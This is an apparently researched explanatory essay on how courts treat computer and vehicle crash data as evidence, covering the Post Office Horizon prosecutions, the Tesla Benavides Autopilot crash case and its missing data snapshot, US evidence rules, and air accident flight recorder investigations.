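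Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made computers an exception to the general presumption that machines work properly. Anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the record. The Law Commission recommended repealing the section, arguing that it did not address the most common problem, people entering wrong data, and that a party holding a printout from someone else's computer might be unable to meet the requirement. The repeal took effect in 2000, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*, and the presumption then applied to computers as well.

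The Post Office, which prosecuted its own branch managers, was one organisation that wanted the change. It wrote to the Law Commission in 1995 that it would struggle to prosecute unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate, according to GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*.

In principle, a defendant can rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the record is reliable. The prosecution must still prove guilt in either case. But the evidence of a fault is often in error records that the other side holds. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, objects that the burden falls on the party who knows less about the system.

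### The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

Fujitsu supplied Horizon, the software that kept the accounts of Post Office branches. Self-employed managers called subpostmasters ran most branches, and their contracts made them responsible for many losses. When a branch held less cash than Horizon calculated it should, the Post Office generally demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

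Mayer Brown reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports more than 700 between 2000 and 2015, probably because it counts only the cases that the Post Office brought itself. Mayer Brown reports only 90 in the 11 years before 1999, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996.

The convictions rose from about eight a year to more than 50. That increase was a good reason to check the system, although it could not alone show whether Horizon was creating false losses or revealing thefts that paper accounts had hidden. Instead, each conviction seemed to confirm that the Post Office's data were right. Subpostmasters could not easily see the pattern because Post Office staff told many of them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon.

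The case of Seema Misra shows how hard the presumption was to rebut. Misra ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, where Horizon showed a shortfall of about £74,000. She blamed the system, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for data about its faults, but the trial went ahead without much of it. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution, and in 2010 the jury convicted her of theft. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, but without it, a defendant could only argue that something might have gone wrong.

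A group of 555 claimants eventually obtained the error records by suing the Post Office. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He ruled that the first version of the system was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

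In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It held that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability but had not properly investigated them or disclosed them to defendants. The Post Office had treated a shortfall in the accounts as a proven loss and in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing. The court ruled that the 39 could not have had fair trials and that prosecuting them at all had been an affront to justice.

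In each case, the court asked whether Horizon's data had been essential to the prosecution. It quashed convictions where there was no independent evidence that money had gone missing, and upheld three where it decided the case had not depended on Horizon. In May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed convictions from the Horizon period as a group.

The Horizon cases differ from sudden-acceleration crashes in two ways that favour car manufacturers. A Horizon bug only had to falsify the accounts, because the missing money often did not exist. In a sudden-acceleration crash the car did speed up, so a machine fault would have to cause both the movement and the false pedal reading. Investigators had also documented many Horizon bugs, whereas nobody has shown a common-cause fault that occurs by itself in a Tesla on the road. The cases are more alike in who held the evidence. A subpostmaster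 without Fujitsu's error log was in much the same position as a driver without the manufacturer's source code and fault records.

### Should courts keep the presumption?

Computer scientists object that the presumption treats software like a mechanical instrument. A worn mechanical part often causes repeated trouble that its user can notice, but a program can process a million transactions correctly and then fail on an unusual combination of inputs without any visible sign. Testimony that a computer seemed to be working is therefore weak evidence that a particular entry is correct. In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby accepts that the presumption speeds up litigation but considers it naive. He suggests that people infer reliability from how impressive computers are.

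"Working properly" is also an ambiguous test. A computer can follow its program exactly and still produce a false record if the program is wrong or a sensor gives it a false value.

In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (2025), Lawal, Paul and colleagues at Northumbria and Leicester universities argue that prosecutors should have to prove that software is reliable. This would put the burden on the side with better access to the system, a real improvement over the Horizon cases, though access varies. Police who download a log from a crashed car may understand it no better than the driver does, because the manufacturer holds the design information.

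The main case for the presumption is practical. In 2024 the government of the time said that "almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent", and that changing the burden could hold up prosecutors. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, replied that the law should not leave such common evidence unexamined. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records both arguments. Making prosecutors prove the accuracy of every undisputed text message and phone bill would waste a great deal of time. But this objection is much weaker when the defendant has a specific reason to challenge a record and the case depends on it.

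Other countries provide some evidence that stricter rules are workable. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who campaigned for the subpostmasters, described a letter from the justice minister comparing several legal systems. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German rules require systems to pass formal tests, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. Arbuthnot pointed out that criminal justice there had "not ground to a halt". However, a one-line comparison doesn't show how strictly judges apply these rules, and an unaltered file may still contain an entry that was wrong when it was first recorded.

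Abolishing the presumption would not have prevented every failure in the Horizon cases. The Ministry of Justice acknowledged that changing it would not stop parties from misleading a court about the accuracy of their evidence, according to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*. Regardless of the presumption, the Post Office had a duty to disclose information that could help the defence.

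Bringing back section 69 might not be enough either. Courts applied it lightly. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case from the early 1990s, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working. Some Post Office branches used an earlier accounting program called Capture in the 1990s, while section 69 was still in force. According to Parallel Parliament, the Labour peer Lord Beamish said that the program was wrong and relied on floppy disks that could become corrupted, and that fewer than 30 convictions were in question. The first of these cases has gone to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office is opposing it. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reports that an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe. If the courts agree, section 69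 will have failed to protect those defendants.

### What has happened since the 2025 call for evidence

On 21 January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published a call for evidence on the presumption, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The ministry considered treating software-generated evidence differently from general digital material such as text messages and social media posts. The call closed that April, and its page is still headed "Closed call for evidence", which suggests that the government has not published a response. In March 2026 Lord Keen, speaking for the opposition, complained that the government had had long enough and that peers were still waiting for an update (Parallel Parliament).

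Some peers tried to change the law without waiting. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment that would have required prosecutors to offer "a reasonable demonstration" that their hardware and software were reliable, according to Parallel Parliament. Her revised version in March, which answered much of the practical objection, would have removed the presumption but let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after the minister, Baroness Levitt, indicated she preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure.

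The judges and lawyers who write those rules were cautious. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had raised the issue. Its next rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, were made on 29 June and did not amend the part on hearsay, where such changes would most naturally go.

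The draft changes were also narrower than abolition and were meant to improve compliance with existing laws on business documents and on machine output that depends on information from people. Those laws could help a defendant challenge figures that an employee had typed in, but they would probably help a driver less, because a pedal reading comes from a sensor. The reform effort has concentrated on criminal cases, although Arbuthnot asked the minister to consider the civil rules too.

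### Proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707

US federal courts usually ask the party offering a machine's record to show that it comes from a process that produces accurate results, a method of authentication described in Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a criticism that the rule confuses whether a record is what its owner says it is with whether it is right. But the committee's adviser warned that abolishing the rule could cause problems for simple machine evidence.

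Expert witnesses face a stricter test. Rule 702 requires their opinions to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. But a party might avoid that test by presenting a machine's conclusion without an expert, such as through an employee who only pressed a button. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives the original text, which applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert but exempted "basic scientific instruments".

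The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice opposed. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said courts were already seeing AI evidence without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. Others thought it was too early for a rule, and most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. The American Bar Association called the proposal redundant because courts could use the existing rules on expert testimony, as LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports.

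On 7 May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. Its report (2026) sets out a new draft for further study. The draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

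Even if the committee adopts the new draft of Rule 707, it will probably not cover an ordinary EDR. The draft defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and a stored pedal voltage is none of these. The definition fits driver-assistance software better, because that software might record a conclusion that the driver had stopped watching the road or that an object ahead was a parked car. If Tesla offered such a record without an expert, and the conclusion was one that would normally require expert testimony, the company would have to show that the software had reached it reliably. But a manufacturer in a crash case usually calls an engineer to explain its data. Rule 702 already applies to that engineer's testimony, so Rule 707 would change little.

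## What happens when the manufacturer's crash data is missing or withheld?

A court can consider crash data only if someone produces it. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in 2019, Tesla said it did not have the most detailed record of what its Autopilot software had detected, although the record had been on the company's servers since the night of the crash. A jury later awarded $243 million against Tesla, which argues that the dispute over the data unfairly influenced the verdict.

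### The crash and the upload

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and was looking for it when the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

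The disputed record was the car's collision snapshot, which included video from its cameras. Engineers can use a snapshot to make an "augmented video" of what the software detected and planned to do. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui of the Washington Post, reports that the car uploaded the snapshot automatically and Tesla's server confirmed receipt. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, which is standard practice in Teslas.

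Unlinking a file removes the entry the computer uses to find it, but the contents stay on the memory chip until new data overwrites them. Within minutes of the crash, Tesla therefore had the only copy that anyone could open by ordinary means.

### The visit to the service centre

Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* quotes the trial testimony of David Riso, the police officer who investigated the death. In May 2019 Riso asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena to get the crash data. The lawyer said a letter would be enough and told him what to write in it. Tesla sent him call logs and the owner's manual, but not the snapshot. Electrek concludes that the lawyer worded the letter to keep the snapshot from the police, but the testimony doesn't show why he chose that wording.

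In June, Riso removed two computers from the wreck, one for the centre screen and one for Autopilot, and took them to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, which held the unlinked snapshot. Evidence then emerged that this computer had transmitted data during the visit, and Tesla withdrew the technician's account.

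Switching on the computer could have destroyed the snapshot, though in this case the data survived. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that turning it on would start automatic processes, possibly including a software update, that write to the same memory.

### The search and the recovery

Benavides's sister sued Tesla in April 2021, and from May 2023 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the crash data and an augmented video. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) gives the fullest official account of what followed. Tesla produced forward-facing camera video and diagnostic logs, but said it could not find a snapshot.

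Tesla explained that its system normally lists each snapshot under an identification number for the car's Autopilot computer. It then splits the file for storage and lists the parts under a second number for the trip. Tesla said it searched for both numbers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any further logs and augmented video that existed, but the two sides could not agree on the wording of a written order. Tesla said in May that it had no more log data. In August the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years.

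Tesla suggested powering on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected because this would put the data at risk. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to work from a forensic copy, which duplicates everything on the memory chip, including space the computer treats as empty. In October 2024 he opened the copy and within minutes found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

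Electrek reports that the recovered data also included the snapshot's checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If Tesla's server copy gave the same code, the plaintiffs could be confident that nobody had altered it since the crash. (Electrek dates Tesla's admission that it had the file to May 2025, but the court's order of 14 April already records it.)

Why Tesla's search failed is still disputed. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, an engineer who managed part of the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data. Both accounts could be partly right if someone removed the index entries but left the files in storage. That would explain why searching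 by number found nothing, but the court did not establish that it happened.

### What the snapshot showed

The hacker used the recovered data to make an augmented video, which the plaintiffs showed to the jury. The software detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and planned a path straight through the parked SUV. In their request for sanctions, the plaintiffs also said that log data showed the radar detecting the SUV from more than 350 feet. At a constant 62 mph, those distances leave very little time:

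| Detection | Distance | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| SUV, by radar (the plaintiffs' reading of the log) | more than 350 feet | about 3.8 seconds |
| Vehicle, in the augmented video | about 170 feet | 1.9 seconds |
| Pedestrian, in the augmented video | about 116 feet | 1.3 seconds |

A car braking hard on a dry road, at 0.8 g, needs about 160 feet to stop from 62 mph. Full automatic braking at 170 feet could therefore have narrowly prevented the crash. A warning at that point would have been too late for a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react, because the car would have covered another 136 feet before he braked. A warning at 350 feet could have worked. The plaintiffs' argument that the car should have warned McGee therefore depends more on the radar log than on the video. However, a radar echo from a stationary object may come from a road sign or a bridge, so the car could have detected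 the SUV without recognising it as a hazard.

The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, a claim that did not depend on those few seconds. Moore testified that the car's map data marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, yet Autopilot stayed on and gave no warning to take over. Without the Autopilot computer's data, the plaintiffs would have had trouble proving what information the car's software had about the road.

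Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the snapshot was "an amazingly helpful piece of information" because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash while the driver was pressing the accelerator. The evidence can support both sides' main points, that McGee could have seen the road was ending if he had been looking and that Tesla could have stopped him from using Autopilot there.

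### Why the judge did not find intent

The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom either to enter a default judgment, which would have decided the case against Tesla without a trial, or to rule that the car was defective. They accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Smith later told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" and blamed a "perfect storm" of circumstances.

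On 14 April 2025 Bloom refused both requests. She did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had intended to avoid producing the data, and described its conduct as a "negligent failure". She also found that the delay had not seriously harmed the plaintiffs' case, because by then they had all the data and the trial was still three months away. She ordered Tesla to repay the plaintiffs' legal and expert costs for obtaining, evaluating and testing the snapshot and the video.

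Bloom's finding means that the plaintiffs had not proved intent under a standard she called "exceptionally high" for a default judgment, not that Tesla had proved its explanation. She also assessed only the harm to the lawsuit. The police had investigated Benavides's death without the snapshot, and the plaintiffs recovered it only because the Highway Patrol had kept the computer and nobody had overwritten its memory.

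Repaying costs is a weak deterrent. Suppose a company could avoid $40 million in liability by hiding a record, but if caught would owe that liability plus $1 million in costs. Hiding the record would save it money on average unless the chance of being caught were above about 98%. The risk of criminal charges or an angry jury might still deter a company.

A different Florida case has stronger proof of intent. It concerned a 2021 crash that killed Nicholas Garcia and Jazmin Alcala, whose families blamed a defect or a faulty repair, according to Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for ‘willful’ and ‘deliberate’ violations in fatal crash lawsuit*. CleanTechnica (2025) quotes the judge's ruling that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of two 2023 discovery orders about internal test records. Tesla produced about 5,200 pages in March 2025, without the requested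 reports. On 25 July, four days before the sanctions hearing, it produced 123,000 pages of reports and other test material.

In that case, the judge could compare Tesla's conduct with specific orders issued almost two years earlier, and did not have to work out why a search had failed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* wrongly attributes the finding of wilful violations to the judge in *Benavides*.

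### How the missing data reached the jury

Although Bloom had not found intent, the jury heard a great deal about how Tesla handled the data. According to Tesla's motion, three witnesses testified only about that. Bloom eventually ruled that the evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. But she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that the same evidence showed Tesla's "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects.

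Tesla objects that a car's design is either defective or not when the company sells it, and that nothing the company does after a crash can change that. This is a strong argument, but a company that deliberately hides a record probably expects it to be damaging, which is some indirect evidence that the product is defective. That reasoning works only if the company hid the record on purpose, which Bloom had said the plaintiffs had not shown.

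Nobody knows how much the issue affected the jury. Tesla quotes Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' main expert witness on liability, as telling the press that she thought the jury understood the punitive damages to be for a cover-up, but she was not on the jury.

### The award and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. Tesla owed only its own share of the compensatory damages:

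| | Total losses | McGee's share (67%) | Tesla's share (33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $39.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $129 million | $86.4 million | $42.6 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, none of it assigned to McGee, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

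Tesla argues that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the company's share of the compensatory damages, or about $128 million, and that the US Constitution limits them to the share itself, $42.6 million. The punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share but only about 1.6 times the victims' total losses, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported the company, as did several business groups in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The groups argue that the verdict will discourage manufacturers from adding safety features, because a jury may then punish them for not adding more. Their brief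 lists two issues, Tesla's liability and the size of the punitive award, and neither concerns the missing data. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

### When lost data counts against the company that lost it

In US federal courts, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Benavides's family sued almost two years after the crash, but by May 2019 Tesla's lawyer was already dealing with a police officer investigating a death. The company would therefore struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a lawsuit. The duty is less clear after a minor crash. A driver who wants the vehicle log can write to the manufacturer, say that a claim is likely and ask it to keep the data. The letter makes a later deletion much harder to excuse, though it does not entitle the driver to see the log.

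Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. Under the rule, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada explained in *Lopez v. Cardenas Markets, LLC* (2023), a court first decides whether a party had a duty to preserve the data, whether it lost the data by failing to take reasonable steps, and whether the data can be restored or replaced. If the data cannot be recovered and its loss harms the other side, the court may do no more than is necessary to cure that harm. The court must find that the party acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of the data before it may presume that the data was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case.

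Bloom decided the request under Rule 37(b), which covers disobedience of court orders, rather than Rule 37(e). By then, the hacker had recovered the snapshot. If the hacker had failed, the plaintiffs would have had to prove intent to get an adverse inference. They would also have lacked their best evidence that Tesla ever had the file, because the server's confirmation was on the same chip.

Before the rule changed in 2015, some federal courts allowed an adverse inference when a party had lost data through negligence. Allman (2020) quotes a description of the new rule's stricter intent requirement as its "biggest change." The reasoning is that a careless company is about as likely to lose records that help it as records that hurt it, so an accidental loss is not evidence of what the record contained.

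That reasoning is sound when a court knows that the loss was accidental, but often it does not. Suppose a company accidentally loses 5% of all crash records and deliberately destroys 20% of those that would harm its case. About 24% of the harmful records will then go missing, compared with 5% of the helpful ones. Because harmful records are almost five times as likely to go missing, a record's absence is evidence that it was harmful, even when nobody can prove what happened to it. If the company never destroys records deliberately, the absence is no evidence of what the record contained, but an outsider rarely knows whether that is the case.

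The company usually holds the proof of intent too, in access logs, deletion records and employees' memories. In *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona held that a party seeking sanctions for lost evidence has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities. But it is much harder to show what an employee was thinking than to show that the company was careless. In *Collins v. AutoZone, Inc*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada found after a hearing that the company had lost evidence and harmed the plaintiff's case, but did not find intent, so an adverse inference under Rule 37(e) was unavailable.

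As a middle course, a judge who has not found intent can let both sides tell the jury how the data was lost, as long as the judge does not instruct jurors to presume that it was unfavourable. Allman (2024) notes that some judges also leave the question of intent to the jury. The case then does not depend entirely on one finding by the judge, but as *Benavides* shows, it is hard to tell whether jurors punished a company for its product or for its handling of the data.

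### Zhang Yazhou's case in China

In February 2021, Zhang Yazhou's father crashed the family's Tesla Model 3 in Henan province, and the family said that the brakes had failed. In April, Zhang climbed onto a Tesla at the Shanghai motor show in protest. Three days later, Tesla released part of the car's data, covering the minute before the crash, to a Chinese newspaper.

Tesla said the car was travelling at 118.5 km/h when the driver last pressed the brake, and had slowed to 48.5 km/h by the time it crashed. It also said that the brake pressure was fairly low for the first 2.7 seconds and then rose, and that both the anti-lock and automatic emergency braking systems worked. This is good evidence against a total brake failure but weaker evidence against a partial one, because in most cars a power-assist system multiplies the force of the driver's foot. Low pressure could therefore mean either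 that the driver braked gently or that the assistance was weak.

Tesla also said the driver had braked more than 40 times in the half hour before the crash. The data from that braking could help test the two explanations, particularly if it included how far the pedal had moved. If similar pedal movements had produced much higher brake pressure earlier in the journey, that would suggest a fault. Zhang could not make that comparison from the company's summary.

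Tesla sued Zhang for defamation and won. A Shanghai court ordered her to apologise and pay about 170,000 yuan (roughly $23,000). In a separate case, a Beijing court ordered Tesla in September 2025 to give her the complete driving data for the 30 minutes before the crash. Tesla appealed, and it is unclear whether she has received the data.

The order came more than four years after the crash and after Zhang had lost the defamation case. The order does not show that the brakes failed, and the full data may support Tesla. But a customer who accuses a company of selling a faulty product should be able to examine the relevant data before a court decides whether the accusation was false.

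### Choosing what to publish

Tesla can release crash data quickly when the data supports its account. After the Katy crash, it published the car's speed and accelerator reading before federal investigators did. But in *Benavides*, the plaintiffs spent about 17 months asking for a snapshot that Tesla already had, and then recovered it themselves.

The comparison is not entirely fair. Tesla said it could not find the snapshot, whereas nothing suggests it had trouble finding the Katy data. Investigators also agreed with its main claim about Katy, so Tesla did not mislead the public about the accelerator reading. But when a company chooses which crashes to discuss and which figures to release, even accurate statements can make its cars look safer than they are.

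Tesla now appears able to search its records for many crashes at once. In February, the company told NHTSA that it would soon finish a list of incidents and could then search for the associated EDR, video and other data (NHTSA, 2026). It asked for until 9 March to put the files into a readable format. A few weeks is reasonable for a large request, and suggests that finding the data for a single crash need not take years.

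Outsiders may now find it harder to recover data without Tesla's help. The hacker who found the snapshot told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had tightened its controls, and that he could not extract the data if the same crash happened today. Tighter security protects owners' privacy and makes tampering harder, but it also removes the only check that worked in *Benavides*, which was data recovery by someone outside the company.

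The public version of Tesla's reports to NHTSA has also left out important details. Since 2021 the agency has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Manufacturers can ask the agency to keep three items confidential, and for years Tesla asked it to withhold all three: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions for which the system was designed, and the written description of the crash.

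The missing or withheld details are often the ones an outsider most needs. Researchers could use the software version to check whether crashes became more common after an update. Whether Autopilot was being used on a suitable road was a central issue in *Benavides*. The written description could show whether the driver took over just before impact. Without these details, researchers can do little more than count crashes, and even the counts are hard to compare because Tesla's cars report crashes automatically, while some manufacturers depend on customers to report them.

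The Washington Post sued for access to the withheld details, and Tesla told the court in 2025 that competitors could use them to judge its progress. That is plausible for software versions, but much less so for a plain description of a crash. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has generally allowed NHTSA to publish its descriptions. NHTSA receives the full reports and can still investigate, but the redactions stop an injured driver, or a researcher who doubts the agency's conclusions, from finding similar crashes to compare.

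## How do air accident investigators obtain the manufacturer's evidence?

In *Benavides*, a police officer took the crashed Tesla's computers to a Tesla service centre. After an airliner crash, government investigators normally take charge of the flight recorders, and a public laboratory reads them. The manufacturer still supplies much of the expertise, but its engineers work under officials who may find the company at fault. When French officials did not follow the usual procedure after an Airbus crash in 1988, the argument over the recorders lasted more than a decade.

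### What flight recorders save

A large airliner must carry two recorders. The flight data recorder saves measurements from the aircraft's sensors and computers. The cockpit voice recorder saves the crew's speech, radio calls, warnings and background noise. *More than 75 years devoted to air safety* (Grassineau, Adès and colleagues, 2025), a history of the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA), explains that each recorder sits near the tail, where crash damage tends to be lightest, in a case that resists impact, fire and water.

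Early data recorders saved fewer than a dozen measurements, such as speed, altitude and heading. They showed what the aircraft did, but not what the crew or autopilot had commanded. The BEA reviewed 37 accidents and serious incidents from 1960 to 1970 and judged that extra data, including control positions and autopilot status, would have been essential in at least seven. By 1989 a typical data recorder kept several dozen measurements for 25 hours, and a voice recorder kept the last 30 minutes of sound.

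Investigators can also use the voice recorder to check the data recorder, because a microphone does not depend on the aircraft's other sensors. After an Airbus A310 crashed in Thailand, the Thai authorities said the trim, which adjusts the tail to hold the nose up or down, had moved by itself. Philippe Plantin de Hugues, a BEA sound specialist, knew that the pilot's trim button clicks when pressed or released. By his account, the clicks on the recording matched the trim's movements. A false electronic command would not have produced those clicks.

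However, both recorders need electrical power. In 1993 the captain of an Air Inter A320 shut down both engines by reflex when a warning sounded after take-off, and both recorders stopped. He restarted the engines, landed and admitted what he had done. If the aircraft had crashed, the recordings would have had a gap at the most important moment.

### Who runs the investigation

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating air accidents. The country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each appoint a representative, who may bring advisers from the manufacturer. Airbus writes in *Safety investigation* that its role is advisory and that it keeps staff on standby to help collect data at crash sites.

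A country whose citizens died has a smaller role. Its experts may visit the scene, see the facts that the lead country releases and receive the final report, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. The lead country should produce a preliminary report within 30 days.

Under *Annex 13* (2024), from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, the sole aim of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Courts can still assign blame in separate proceedings. In May 2026, for example, a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter over a 2009 crash (DW, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash*, 2026).

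Separate investigations can still compete for the same evidence, because a judge wants to preserve a broken part that an engineer may need to handle or cut open. After the Concorde crash near Paris in 2000, the French judicial authorities would not let British investigators take a crucial metal strip out of its sealed plastic bag. A 2010 European regulation strengthened safety investigators' right of access to the site and the evidence, and the BEA and the French justice ministry agreed on detailed procedures in 2014.

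### How a laboratory reads the recorders

The laboratory converts the stored data into speeds, angles and control positions, and leaves the original recording unchanged so that others can repeat the work. Investigators then look for decoding errors and badly adjusted sensors. They compare the crash flight with earlier flights on the same recorder and test flights whose data the manufacturer has kept. Finally, they align the data with the voice recording and air traffic control's recordings.

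Data from those earlier flights can show that a sensor had been misreading for days. A car's EDR saves only a few seconds of data, so investigators can't make the same comparison. Even 25 hours of data would not reveal a fault that first appeared during the crash, which is one reason the sound and outside recordings are valuable.

A laboratory can also introduce errors. After a Boeing 737 crashed off Egypt in 2004, the Egyptian laboratory's new equipment produced a poor voice recording with only three of the four tracks. Plantin de Hugues sent a tape of a take-off recorded for an earlier investigation in Algeria, which he knew had four clear tracks. It also came out badly, so the equipment was at fault. He adjusted it and recovered all four tracks from the crash recording.

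The choice of laboratory also affects whether people trust the result. Thailand sent its A310 recorders to the United States because officials there thought the BEA and Airbus were too close. In 2019 Ethiopia sent the recorders from a crashed Boeing 737 MAX to the BEA despite American pressure (Creedy, 2019, *First pictures as battered Ethiopian black boxes reach Paris*). The country that built an aircraft often has the most relevant expertise and the strongest interest in protecting the manufacturer.

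### The dispute over the Habsheim recorders

On 26 June 1988 a new Air France A320 with 136 people on board flew low over an air show at Habsheim, in eastern France. It hit the trees beyond the runway, and three passengers died. The captain, Michel Asseline, said the engines had not responded when he asked for power. The A320's thrust levers send electronic signals to the engine computers, so his claim resembled those of drivers who blame an electronic throttle.

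Both recorders survived, and the French civil aviation authority (DGAC), which regulated the industry, had them transported. France's accident investigation bureau (BEA) had arranged for a flight test centre to prepare the data recorder overnight and read it the next morning with a BEA investigator present. Instead, the centre read it during the night, did not check the results, and gave the printouts to a man from outside the BEA. He left with the graphs and the most important pages, and presented the data at a meeting before the BEA had begun its analysis.

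Robert Davidson, then head of the BEA, wrote in notes for the trial that "gross errors were made". He added that because only the DGAC had spoken publicly, many people thought it was acting as "judge and jury". A lawyer who represented the DGAC recalled that the transport minister had called the crash a piloting error that evening.

These failures made an accusation of tampering harder to answer, though they are not evidence of it. Asseline's supporters alleged that the recorders had been outside judicial control for ten days. *investigation air france 296* (2009) repeats this allegation and a 1998 claim by a forensic institute in Lausanne that someone had substituted the recorders. Critics also compared the cockpit and control tower recordings and alleged that four seconds were missing. Airbus replied that the critics' expert had misaligned the recordings because he misunderstood the data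 showing when the crew was transmitting by radio.

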